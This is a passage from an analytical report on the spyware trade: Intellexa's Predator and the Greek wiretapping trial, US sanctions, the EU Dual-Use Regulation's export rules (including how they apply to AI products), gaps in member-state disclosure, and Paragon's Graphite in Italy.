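| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Developed Predator at first | July 2023 |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Took over development | July 2023 |
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Developed software and exported surveillance tools | July 2023 |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resold technology and held assets | July 2023 |
| Thalestris Limited | Ireland | Held the distribution rights to Predator and acted as financial holding company | March 2024 |
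| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions | September 2024 |

Export licensing works best when the same officials can see the product, the seller and the buyer, which may not happen with a group like this. Macedonian officials might see code going to a sister company in Greece, and Irish officials might see a contract and a payment but no software leaving Ireland. The authority that receives the licence application learns the buyer's name, but the group has some choice over where it applies. Greece, Ireland and Hungary all apply European Union (EU) export rules, but each decides on its own licences, and North Macedonia is outside the EU.

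American officials thought Intellexa used its corporate structure to escape control. The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* quotes their description of an "opaque web of corporate entities, which are designed to avoid accountability". The structure alone does not prove that intent, because many honest software firms keep their programmers in one country and their intellectual property in another, often for tax reasons.

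Vögele found another company in trade records, Pulse FZCO, which was probably a front for shipping Intellexa's products. In October 2023 it sent goods directly to Botswana's intelligence directorate, and about a month later Recorded Future saw the first Predator activity linked to Botswana. In the same month Pulse sent a Kazakh importer goods worth about $12.4 million, under vague labels such as a hardware and software system for "data analysis". A customs officer would have little reason to connect that label with the control list's entry for intrusion software. The records do not show what was in the boxes, so the link to Predator is inferred from the timing, the buyers and the company's connections.

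Greece, however, knew who the buyer was when it approved some exports. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that the Greek foreign ministry had acknowledged granting Intellexa two export licences in November 2021, and that Greece had allowed the company to sell Predator to Madagascar. Greece is partly excused because Citizen Lab did not publicly expose Predator until a month after the licences were granted. But Madagascar's poor record on political freedom was already public knowledge, so better sharing of information between countries would not have stopped that sale.

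### Koukakis, Androulakis and the government's account

Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who covered corruption in Greek banking, discovered in March 2022 that someone had infected his phone with Predator. Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also wiretapped him by ordinary means. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, learned that he had been a Predator target while a member of the European Parliament, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). EYP had also wiretapped him in 2021, when he was running for the party leadership.

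The head of EYP and a senior aide to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis lost their posts in August 2022. Mitsotakis, who had placed EYP under his own office in 2019, said that the wiretap on Androulakis was legal but wrong and that he had not known of it. His government denied that any state body had bought or used Predator. If that is true, private individuals hacked the phones of journalists, military officers and some of the government's own ministers.

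The overlap between the two kinds of surveillance makes this hard to believe in full. Greek newspapers have reported that EYP wiretapped 27 of the 87 people whom a court later counted as Predator victims. Greece's communications privacy authority recorded 15,475 wiretap orders on national security grounds in 2021. Even if each order had covered a different person, that would be only about 0.15% of a population of roughly 10.5 million. If the two groups of targets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

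87 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.13 people

The comparison is unfair to the government, because ministers and editors attract far more attention from every kind of spy than the average Greek, and the wiretaps may have spanned more than one year. But the Predator targets would have to be about 200 times as likely as the average Greek to be wiretapped to produce an overlap of 27 by chance. Whoever chose them probably shared interests or information with someone at EYP, though the overlap does not show that EYP ran the spyware.

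### Four convictions, none of them of officials

On 26 February 2026 an Athens misdemeanour court convicted four people, as ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) reports:

- Tal Dilian
- Sara Hamou, his former wife and business partner, who specialised in setting up companies offshore
- Felix Bitzios, an Intellexa executive
- Yiannis Lavranos, who owned the Greek security firm that bought Predator

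The Greek newspaper To Vima lists the offences as interfering with a personal data filing system, violating the confidentiality of communications, and illegally accessing an information system or data. Some were completed and others only attempted. The prosecution had begun with 116 alleged targets. The judge excluded 20 cases in which the defendants had sent only test messages, along with two others, and counted 87 victims after allowing for overlapping identities. He also ended proceedings over 108 people who had not filed a formal complaint, which Greek law requires for some privacy offences, though the requirement is poorly suited to secret surveillance.

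The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, but the law caps time served for misdemeanours at eight years. It suspended the sentences pending appeal. According to Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026), this was the first time a Greek court had held spyware executives accountable for how their technology was used. Dilian told ICIJ that the verdict was inconsistent with the evidence and that others were making him a scapegoat. The appeal hearing was still to come at the start of December 2026, according to Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026).

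No official stood trial with the four defendants. A Supreme Court investigation had cleared EYP and political officials of wrongdoing in July 2024. The Athens judge nevertheless found that the four had acted with third parties. He sent the trial record to prosecutors to consider further suspects and possible espionage charges.

In July 2026 Dilian contradicted the government by stating in a court document that he had lawfully sold Predator to Greek state authorities, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). Because he is appealing against a conviction, he has good reason to say that his customer was the state. His statement therefore needs support from contracts or payments, but it should at least have been investigated. That month, Koukakis's lawyer asked the Supreme Court's prosecutors to reopen the case. *Στο αρχείο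 και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* (Μουστάκα, 2026) reports that in November the prosecutors shelved a separate espionage complaint by an EYP officer and declined to open new inquiries.

Eight of the victims are also suing Intellexa and people they link to it in civil court for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

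### American sanctions and the removals

The US Commerce Department acted against Intellexa before any court did. On 18 July 2023 it put the two Cytrox companies, Intellexa S.A. and Intellexa Limited on the Entity List for trafficking in tools for breaking into computer systems. It left out Thalestris, which held the rights to distribute Predator. Pulse FZCO made its shipments to Botswana and Kazakhstan three months after the listing.

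On 5 March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and five companies, this time including Thalestris. These were the first American sanctions over the misuse of spyware, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025). Financial sanctions go further than the Entity List because they freeze the target's assets in the United States and bar Americans from almost any dealings with it. Foreign banks that handle the target's money risk sanctions themselves.

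Financial sanctions also suit a scattered group better because they automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people or firms together own at least half. Dilian could not escape them just by founding a new company, though banks and officials would still have to find out who owned it. On 16 September 2024 the Treasury added Bitzios, four other people and the Aliada Group to its sanctions list.

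On 30 December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven individuals: Hamou; Merom Harpaz, whom it had described as a manager of Intellexa S.A.; and Andrea Gambazzi, whom it had identified as the effective owner of Thalestris and Intellexa Limited. The Treasury gave no reason in its notice. It later told Reuters that the removal was part of a normal administrative process after a petition for reconsideration, and that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa, according to The Hacker News' *US Treasury lifts sanctions on three* (2025).

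Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate objected to the lifting of the three designations in a letter of 13 February 2026. On 10 December, Senate staff from both parties had asked the Treasury for a briefing on Intellexa's evasion of sanctions, and the Treasury lifted the designations without giving one. The Treasury has always said that sanctions are meant to change behaviour rather than to punish, and taking people who have left Intellexa off the list is consistent with that. But it published no evidence that the three had left, and the court in Athens convicted Hamou eight weeks after her removal. Dilian, Bitzios and the companies stayed on the list.

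### Did Predator's use fall?

Recorded Future tracks Predator through the servers that customers use to infect phones and collect data. It found that activity declined after the sanctions and public exposure and was still below its earlier level in June 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks*. The decline was not steady, as the company had found new servers by September 2024 and identified a previously unknown customer in Mozambique in 2025.

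In a later count, Vögele found less Predator infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024. Suspected customers in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana stopped communicating with a central layer of servers between March and June 2025, while those in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia continued. Vögele also assessed with medium confidence that a customer in Iraq was active. The customers that stopped may have given up Predator, or they may have moved to servers that Recorded Future had not found, since Intellexa had changed its setup in ways that made detection harder.

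Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) is gloomier, describing Intellexa as "evading restrictions and thriving". Google had just warned several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Angola and Egypt. It did not say when each attack happened, so the warnings do not show whether attacks were increasing or decreasing.

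The sanctions did not stop Predator. In May 2024, two months after Dilian was sanctioned, someone used it to hack Teixeira Cândido, a prominent Angolan journalist who had led the national journalists' union. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, Pakistan, received a link that Amnesty attributes to a Predator attack. Intellexa most likely lost some business but kept enough customers to continue. The sanctions probably contributed to that loss, but they came within months of the Predator Files, a large press investigation of October 2023, and nobody has separated the two effects.

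### Intellexa staff inside a customer's system

In December 2025, Inside Story, *Haaretz* and WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on leaked Intellexa documents and training videos. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) sets out the technical evidence. In one video from mid-2023, an instructor uses a common remote-desktop program to enter a customer's Predator system. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor says it is a live "customer environment".

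The instructor then looks through the system's logs for about half an hour. The logs show an apparently failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the target's internet address and the phone's software version. A menu lists at least ten apparent customers by code name, though some may no longer have been active. Nothing on the screen suggests that the customer had approved the connection.

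Amnesty concludes that staff could also reach the dashboard where the customer chooses targets and reads what Predator has collected, but the evidence for this is less direct. The video shows the dashboard's login page with a username already filled in, which suggests someone had logged in from that computer before. It does not show an Intellexa employee reading a victim's messages. Amnesty accepts that a supplier needs some remote access to repair faults, and says the video cannot prove that staff had access to every customer's system or at all times. Dilian's lawyer replied that he had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else", but did not answer the specific questions about staff access.

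The video and the Polish findings on Pegasus together are evidence that two leading spyware sellers could access customers' systems after delivery. Sellers therefore cannot credibly claim that monitoring is technically impossible, though they may be right that customers would refuse it.

How much a seller could learn depends on how much of a customer's system it can access. Logs like those in the video would let Intellexa count attacks and notice a customer hacking phones in an unexpected country. But staff could rarely tell from those logs whether a target was a reporter or a bomber, because the visible entries contained no name or phone number. They would need the dashboard for that. An independent inspector with access to the tamper-proof log that Ní Aoláin proposed could make the same check without revealing the targets to the seller.

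Even a seller that discovers abuse may be unable to end it. Vögele cites Memento Labs, another spyware company, whose customer reportedly kept using a product it was supposed to have retired.

Sellers also have a legal reason to stay out of their customers' operations. Amnesty points out that a company involved in running its product is more exposed to liability when a customer misuses it. If the Greek convictions are upheld on appeal, staying out may protect sellers less than they had hoped. But the judge found that the four defendants shared a common intent with those who carried out the hacking, so the verdict would not necessarily apply to a company that sold spyware and then ignored how it was used.

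## The European Union's export rules for surveillance technology

Greece approved Intellexa's exports two months after a new EU law on surveillance exports took effect. The law, Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, directs national licensing authorities to consider the risk of repression, and it can apply to surveillance products that are not on any control list. In Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026), the researcher Zach Campbell calls it one of the most progressive regulations of this trade but criticizes how governments apply it. Few AI products clearly fall under it, and many member states will not reveal what surveillance technology they have licensed for export, or to which countries.

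### From FinFisher to the 2021 law

Repressive governments were using European spyware well before Pegasus became publicly known. FinFisher, a product of the Anglo-German company Gamma International, could read a phone's messages and record its calls. In 2013 Citizen Lab found evidence that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, among others, were using it, though Gamma denied that the programs were FinFisher. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold a similar product called Remote Control System. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Ethiopia used both products against opposition members and journalists abroad. The United Arab Emirates used both against Ahmed Mansoor, several years before he became the first known target of Pegasus.

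At the time, European control lists had no entry for spyware. EU countries take most of their list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree to control exports of the same military and dual-use items. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each member applies the list through its own laws. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021) points out that Israel and China, which both have strong surveillance industries, do not belong to the arrangement. Members added equipment for intercepting mobile calls to the list in 2012, after Libya's government had used interception tools on its population. They added spyware and internet surveillance systems in 2013.

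The spyware entry covers the tools that create, deliver or control spyware, along with some of the know-how for developing it, but not the program on the victim's phone. A journalist therefore does not need a licence to carry an infected phone across a border. But people who defend computer systems use much the same tools and know-how to break into their clients' networks and find weak points. They also send working attack code to software makers so that the makers can fix the flaws. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence whenever the software maker was abroad, and that the delay would help attackers.

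The US Commerce Department dropped a draft rule from 2015 after many complaints, which were largely justified, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted information that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. The dispute seems to have made governments cautious. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2024 that the EU's list still contained only surveillance tools designed for police and intelligence agencies. States had avoided listing tools with real civilian uses, which most AI products have, for fear of disrupting the trade in legitimate security products.

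Adding spyware to the EU's export control list gave governments some power over its makers. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permission in 2016, after leaked emails exposed sales to Sudan and other repressive states. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was by then insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey's secret service without a licence. In both cases, officials acted years after researchers first published evidence of abuse.

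In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed going further than Wassenaar by adding a separate EU list and a catch-all clause based on human rights. The European Parliament largely agreed, but several national governments argued that controls should be set internationally. Industry groups warned that a separate list would drive technology companies out of Europe, and argued that exporters could not be expected to assess human rights risks as part of everyday business. The final compromise dropped the separate list but kept a catch-all clause, as van Daalen and colleagues recount.

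### What is on the list

The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The item must monitor, extract, collect or analyse data from computer or telecommunication systems, and any one of these functions is enough. Six categories on the control list can meet this definition.

| Listed category | What it does |
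|---|---|
| Telecommunication interception systems | Capture calls, data and subscriber identities from mobile networks |
| Internet surveillance systems | Search traffic on a national-scale network and map who is in contact with whom |
| Intrusion software | Gives covert remote access to a phone or computer |
| Communication monitoring software | Lets police search and analyse intercepted communications |
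| Items for cryptanalysis | Defeat encryption or the lock on a device |
| Forensic or investigative tools | Copy data from a device, usually over a cable |

A company generally needs a licence to sell these items outside the EU. Most sales within the EU don't require one, so a government can usually buy spyware from a firm in another member state without anyone reviewing the export.

### What exporters and governments must do

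Article 5 of the regulation is the EU's catch-all clause for surveillance products. An exporter needs a licence if a licensing authority informs it that a product is, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter itself is "aware" of such an intended use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also pass a law requiring a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

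Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an exporter counts as aware only if it has "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but exporters must take steps to learn about the risks. The guidelines list red flags, such as evidence that someone has misused a similar product, or a buyer with obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression.

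Almost any police force in an authoritarian state would raise the red flag about government ties, yet a seller could see that flag and still lack positive knowledge of what the police intended. The guidelines describe due diligence as required but only encourage exporters to take the specific steps. Van Daalen and colleagues had argued that the law should require a full human rights impact assessment. Human Rights Watch objects that the clause relies on companies to report risks when doing so may lose them a sale. Germany's export office has warned exporters that deliberately avoiding knowledge of the risks may count as awareness.

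When deciding on licence applications, governments must "take into account all relevant considerations", including a 2008 common EU position on arms exports. That position requires states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. The Dual-Use Regulation does not make refusal mandatory when surveillance technology carries this risk, so an authority that considers the risk and approves the sale anyway has arguably obeyed the law. Human Rights Watch regards this as one of the regulation's main weaknesses.

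Refusals are uncommon. In 2024 member states approved 293 applications to export cyber-surveillance items and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). The refusal rate was

13 ÷ (293 + 13) ≈ 4%

which is down from about 6% in 2023. It is higher than the rate for other dual-use goods, where officials refused between 2% and 3% of the applications they decided individually. A low rate does not prove that officials are lax, because companies may avoid applying for sales that they expect to lose. Without knowing which buyers officials approved, outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 refusals were the right ones.

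### Which AI products need a licence

The control list has no entry for facial recognition, predictive surveillance or language models. An AI product may still need a licence because of its connection with a listed item, under tests that Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explained in a 2026 paper. Software generally needs a licence if its maker specially designed or modified it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technical information, which export law calls "technology", needs one only if it is required for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that the list controls.

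Brockmann applies these tests to the parts of an AI system:

- **Algorithms.** A basic machine-learning method has so many uses that it will rarely count as required for a listed item, even when the finished model needs a licence.
- **Training data.** Raw data are not tied to a purpose, but people who select and label data usually have one in mind. Recordings that someone has labelled to train a listed interception system could therefore need a licence.
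- **Trained models.** These are easiest to classify when a developer built them for a particular system. A model trained to pick out voices in calls captured by listed equipment would probably need a licence, while one sold for many purposes probably would not.

The rules generally exempt software and information in the public domain, which presumably includes many models that anyone can download. They are also difficult to enforce, because developers send models and data over the internet rather than through customs. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

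The catch-all clause covers unlisted products only if they are "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which excludes a great deal. Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of a product's design, though it need not be the only possible use. This excludes a general language model, even if a secret police force buys it to sort through dissidents' messages. It probably also excludes a data-fusion platform designed for banks and hospitals as well as police.

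Van Daalen and colleagues proposed a broader test, based on 1996 Wassenaar guidance, which a product would meet if its design included particular features for covert surveillance. Video software with an added function for following one person from camera to camera might meet this test but not the main-purpose test. The broader test would do more to prevent repression but would also require many more companies to investigate their customers.

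The word "covert" is the hardest part of the definition to apply to facial recognition. The guidelines describe surveillance as covert when people cannot objectively expect it. They exclude ordinary cameras in public places, but say that cameras combined with AI could count as a cyber-surveillance system. Software that analyses stored video could also fall under the definition. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI observe that many of the most worrying uses involve cameras that everyone can see, which makes it hard to call the surveillance covert.

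Surveillance in a public place can be covert under the guidelines if the operator uses the data for a purpose that people do not know about. A commuter who sees a camera on a station platform may expect it to help catch thieves, but not expect the police to compare her face with photographs from last week's rally. Van Daalen and colleagues similarly argue that surveillance is covert if a person does not know whether and how someone is using information to target her. This seems the better reading of a law meant to prevent repression, but an exporter who wanted to avoid applying for a licence could defend the narrower reading, that surveillance is not covert if people can see the camera.

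A licensing authority could therefore use the clause to stop a sale of facial recognition to a repressive police force, but the seller may well conclude that it has no duty to notify the authority. Governments had made only limited use of the clause by October 2024, according to SIPRI, probably in part because exporters did not understand it. Companies had asked for practical examples of products that would need a licence, but the final guidelines did not include the case studies they wanted.

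Brockmann suggests adding facial recognition to the control list, either through Wassenaar or in the EU alone. A seller would then need a licence whether or not it knew what the buyer intended. Agreement in Wassenaar is unlikely because it works by consensus and its members include Russia. The EU has partly avoided this obstacle. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) explains that the Commission has also updated the EU list to reflect member states' commitments to control additional items uniformly. Individual countries can also add items to their national lists, as Germany and Spain have done with systems for storing surveillance data.

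### What governments disclose

Article 26 of the regulation requires the Commission to publish an annual report on surveillance exports, including the number of applications by item, the member states and destinations involved, and the decisions on those applications. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the law expected the report to let journalists and campaigners spot dangerous sales. In January 2024, however, the Commission issued guidelines under which each government reports the technologies and the destinations separately, without linking the two.

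Suppose that a country receives one application to sell spyware to Norway and another to sell an interception system to Azerbaijan. It approves one and refuses the other. Its return to the Commission has four parts:

1. applications by technology: one for spyware, one for interception
2. applications by destination: one for Norway, one for Azerbaijan
3. total approvals: one
4. total refusals: one

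A reader cannot tell which technology was meant for Azerbaijan or whether the sale went ahead. The Commission also combines most of the figures for the whole EU, so a reader cannot see them for each member state.

Human Rights Watch tried to get the underlying returns. Between November 2024 and February 2026, its researchers sent freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 member states, and appealed most of the refusals. The replies fell into three groups:

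- Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden provided documents.
- Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and two Belgian regions said they had reported no such exports.
- Human Rights Watch counted 12 other requests as unsuccessful. Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were among those that refused, and France did not answer.

The Netherlands refused to release the data even though it publishes a version of it on a government website. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities had asked the Commission how to respond to the requests, and their refusals repeated its advice almost word for word. The Commission also refused to release its own copies.

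The seven sets of documents indicate that surveillance technology was exported to more than two dozen countries with records of abusing such technology. This is probably an undercount, because the countries that refused include some of Europe's largest exporters. But the documents do not name the sellers, products or buying agencies, and contain no evidence that any buyer misused a particular item.

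### Bulgaria, Poland and Sweden

Bulgaria's figures listed approvals rather than applications, so some technologies could be matched to destinations. They show that in 2022 Bulgaria approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. By then, researchers had documented the Azerbaijani authorities' surveillance of journalists and civil society. Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry would not discuss the Azerbaijani sales, citing commercial secrecy.

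A month after the study, Human Rights Watch obtained licensing records that named a company, Circles, which is NSO's sister company in Bulgaria. Tal Dilian co-founded it before he started Intellexa. Circles' products exploit weaknesses in the signalling system that telephone networks use to connect calls and find each other's customers, so their users can locate a phone or intercept its calls without installing anything on it. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Circles received licences to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The products included phone-tracking software and a portable device for intercepting phone traffic. The buyers included intelligence services, police, armed forces and private companies.

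The documents appear to be genuine, because their export codes match those in papers that the ministry had released. They show that Bulgaria allowed the sales, but they don't show that Circles delivered anything. The May study often describes licensed items as exported, so it should be read with the same caution. Some of the Circles licences predate the 2021 regulation, so those licences cannot count as failures of the new rules. Circles did not respond to several requests for comment.

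Poland's return covered only one type of technology, interception systems, and included no refusals. Human Rights Watch could therefore tell that Poland had licensed these systems for every destination listed, including Rwanda in 2023. Rwanda's government has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies examine the risk of human rights violations before an export, and that in this case "no such risk was identified".

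The Polish answer is more worrying than a missing procedure would be, because officials had a duty to consider human rights and a process for doing so, yet found no risk in selling interception equipment to a government well known for spying on its critics. They may have had a good reason, such as a buyer with no link to the security services. But Poland has not named the buyer or published the assessment, so outsiders cannot check.

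Sweden gave the Commission only one of the four required tables for each year, and that table listed no applications or approvals for 2023. Yet commercial trade data show that MSAB, a Swedish company, has exported phone-extraction equipment to India every year since 2023. MSAB's products can get past a phone's passcode and encryption and copy its messages, photos, contacts and location history. The company is the main European competitor of Cellebrite, whose equipment Serbian police used on detainees' phones. Sweden's export authority said it had withheld some information for secrecy reasons. It also said that such tools may fall outside the rules because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance.

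The authority has a point, since people usually know when the police have taken their phone. But they may not know what the police copied, or whether officers installed spyware before returning it, as happened to the Serbian student. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone in India had used MSAB's products against dissidents. It did show that a government can buy one of the most powerful tools for searching a phone without the sale appearing in the EU's surveillance figures.

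### Confidentiality, lost sales and the 2026 review

The Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions". That is true, but the Commission wrote the reporting guidelines and helped two governments refuse the requests. It defended the separate tables by saying that so few companies export such items that detailed figures could identify them or reveal commercial secrets. It has also argued that more detail could undercut governments that refuse a sale, presumably because rival suppliers would learn that the buyer was still looking.

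Both concerns are plausible. If a country has only one spyware maker, anyone who reads that the country licensed spyware exports to Azerbaijan can guess the seller. But Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation requires this information to be public and does not require company names. The worry about undercutting applies only to refusals, so the Commission could publish approvals in full and only combined figures for refusals. The Commission also didn't publish its 2022 data until January 2025, when they would have been of little use to a competitor.

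Exporters also argue that stricter European rules would shift sales to companies elsewhere without protecting anyone. A government that Poland turns away can ask an Israeli or Chinese supplier. This is a serious objection to controls that only the EU applies, but the substitute may be less useful to the buyer. Serbian police, for example, could use NoviSpy without an export licence, but only on phones they physically held. The amount of business at stake is hard to judge because the Commission's reporting forms cover the value of refused surveillance exports but not of approved ones. The 293 approvals in 2024 were a tiny share of European dual-use trade, which involved more than 133,000 other authorisations and notifications. Extending the rules to general AI products would affect far more companies.

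*Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (The Star, 2026) reports that when *Looking the Other Way* appeared, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had significantly strengthened its controls and that they needed regular updating. In June 2026 the Commission launched the overall evaluation that the regulation requires, which is meant to identify shortcomings in the current system (European Commission, 2026). It then held a public consultation until 15 October. *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Commission saw a possible need for changes to address new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. Human Rights Watch wants the review to lead to stricter checks on buyers and to reports that link each technology to its destination. The Commission could make the reporting change by rewriting its own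 guidelines, but turning the duty to consider repression into a duty to refuse would need new legislation, and national governments weakened the last proposal.

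## Graphite: contract limits in Italy and purchase by US immigration enforcement

Paragon Solutions was founded in Israel in 2019 by a group that included Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister. It promised to sell its spyware, Graphite, only to democracies, under contracts that would forbid them to use it on journalists and activists. This safeguard was simpler than European export rules, which require officials to predict what a foreign buyer will do. Graphite can enter a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and reportedly reads messaging apps rather than taking over the whole device as Pegasus does.

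Italy's intelligence services bought Graphite. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency at the centre of the Trump administration's mass deportations, appears to have bought it too. Both countries had their own rules on using spyware, so the two cases test limits set by the buyers as well as by the seller.

### What Paragon promised

A Paragon executive told *Forbes* in 2021 that "authoritarian or non-democratic regimes would never be customers", according to The Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Paragon also told ICE that its ethical principles were "hard coded into our business operations and software offering", according to a document quoted in 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*.

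No complete Paragon contract is public. What outsiders know of the Italian terms comes mainly from a parliamentary inquiry:

- The agencies could not use Graphite against journalists or human rights activists, as L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025) reports.
- Paragon's contracts put some countries' phone numbers off limits, but not Italy's. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) infers that a state must pay to protect its citizens from Paragon's other customers, though the passage it quotes does not mention payment.
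- Graphite kept a database and an audit log, which inspectors could search at the agencies' own offices.

Paragon seems to have largely kept its promise to sell only to democratic countries. The Citizen Lab scanned the internet for Paragon's servers and found suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Only Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, is clearly hard to call democratic. However, the scan could not find every customer, and it missed Italy.

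Paragon's sales pitch also told ICE that its staff help customers minimise "the risk of exposure and attribution", which is harder to reconcile with accountability. Police hunting a drug trafficker have good reason to want this secrecy, but it also makes it harder for a journalist to learn who broke into a phone. Graphite hides inside legitimate apps, which leaves fewer traces for an investigator to find.

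### Italy's inquiry and the cancelled contract

WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024 and on 17 December fixed the flaw that Graphite was exploiting. The Citizen Lab's map of Paragon's servers helped WhatsApp trace the attack. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users, including journalists and members of civil society. It did not say that all 90 belonged to those groups, although some later American accounts do. WhatsApp told Italian officials that 61 of the affected accounts were European and seven of those Italian, according to the *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services.

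Three Italians who received warnings let the Citizen Lab examine their phones. Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia helped found Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage, a news site that had reported on links between extremists and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. The researchers found traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones but not on Cancellato's, though his phone may still have been infected. The traces on Caccia's phone continued until 31 January, six weeks after WhatsApp's fix, so either the fix left existing infections in place or the attacker had another way in.

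On 6 February, the Italian government denied knowing anything about the affair. It confirmed on 12 February that it was a Paragon customer, and suspended use of the software on 14 February.

COPASIR held eight hearings between February and April 2025. It lacked the powers of a full commission of inquiry, but its members read the surveillance authorisations and searched Graphite's database and audit log themselves at the foreign and domestic intelligence agencies. Their report, adopted unanimously in June 2025, found that the agencies had acted lawfully. The agencies had used Graphite on a small number of people in cases of suspected terrorism, people smuggling and espionage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian government reportedly admits targeting activists with spyware, ends Paragon contract*. Casarini and Caccia were among the targets, and COPASIR said this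 was because of their suspected links to irregular migration, not their activism.

That finding shows the weakness in Paragon's contract. The clause protected human rights activists, but the agencies regarded these two activists as suspects in a migration inquiry. If a government treats sea rescue as a form of smuggling, its agencies can claim to respect the clause while reading a rescuer's messages. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that both men dispute the justification, as does their associate David Yambio, whom Italian intelligence also targeted. Paragon's public complaints in June 2025 were about the surveillance of journalists.

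Accounts differ on who ended the contract. According to L'Indipendente's account of COPASIR's report, the government suspended it in February because of the media outcry and terminated it on 12 April. Paragon says that it cancelled the contract itself. LaPresse's *Spyware, Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025) reports that the company had offered a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and ended the contracts when the Italian authorities declined. Ten days later, according to LaPresse's *Spyware, Paragon for questions about journalist surveillance ask Italy* (2025), Paragon went further and cited "suspected misuse" beyond the contract's conditions.

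Italian intelligence had rejected the proposed check of its logs as invasive and unverifiable, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The objection was reasonable, since the logs would show a foreign company whom Italy was watching. But the refusal meant Paragon could enforce its own ban only by ending the contract. Paragon also learned of the problem as NSO usually did, when somebody else exposed it.

### The journalists nobody admits hacking

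COPASIR found no evidence that either agency had targeted Cancellato. Italy's police forces, and every prosecutors' office that replied to an inquiry, said they had never used Paragon's products. Paragon said the two intelligence agencies were its only Italian customers.

A week after COPASIR adopted its report, the Citizen Lab announced that Graphite had infected the iPhones of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and an anonymous European journalist. Italian prosecutors have also confirmed that journalists were among Graphite's targets, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

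A foreign customer could have targeted the two journalists, because Paragon had not put Italian numbers off limits. But it is hard to see why a foreign agency would choose journalists at a site best known for investigating Italian politics. An Italian agency would have had a more obvious motive, but COPASIR found nothing implicating one in the logs it searched. The logs may have been incomplete, though nobody has published evidence of that.

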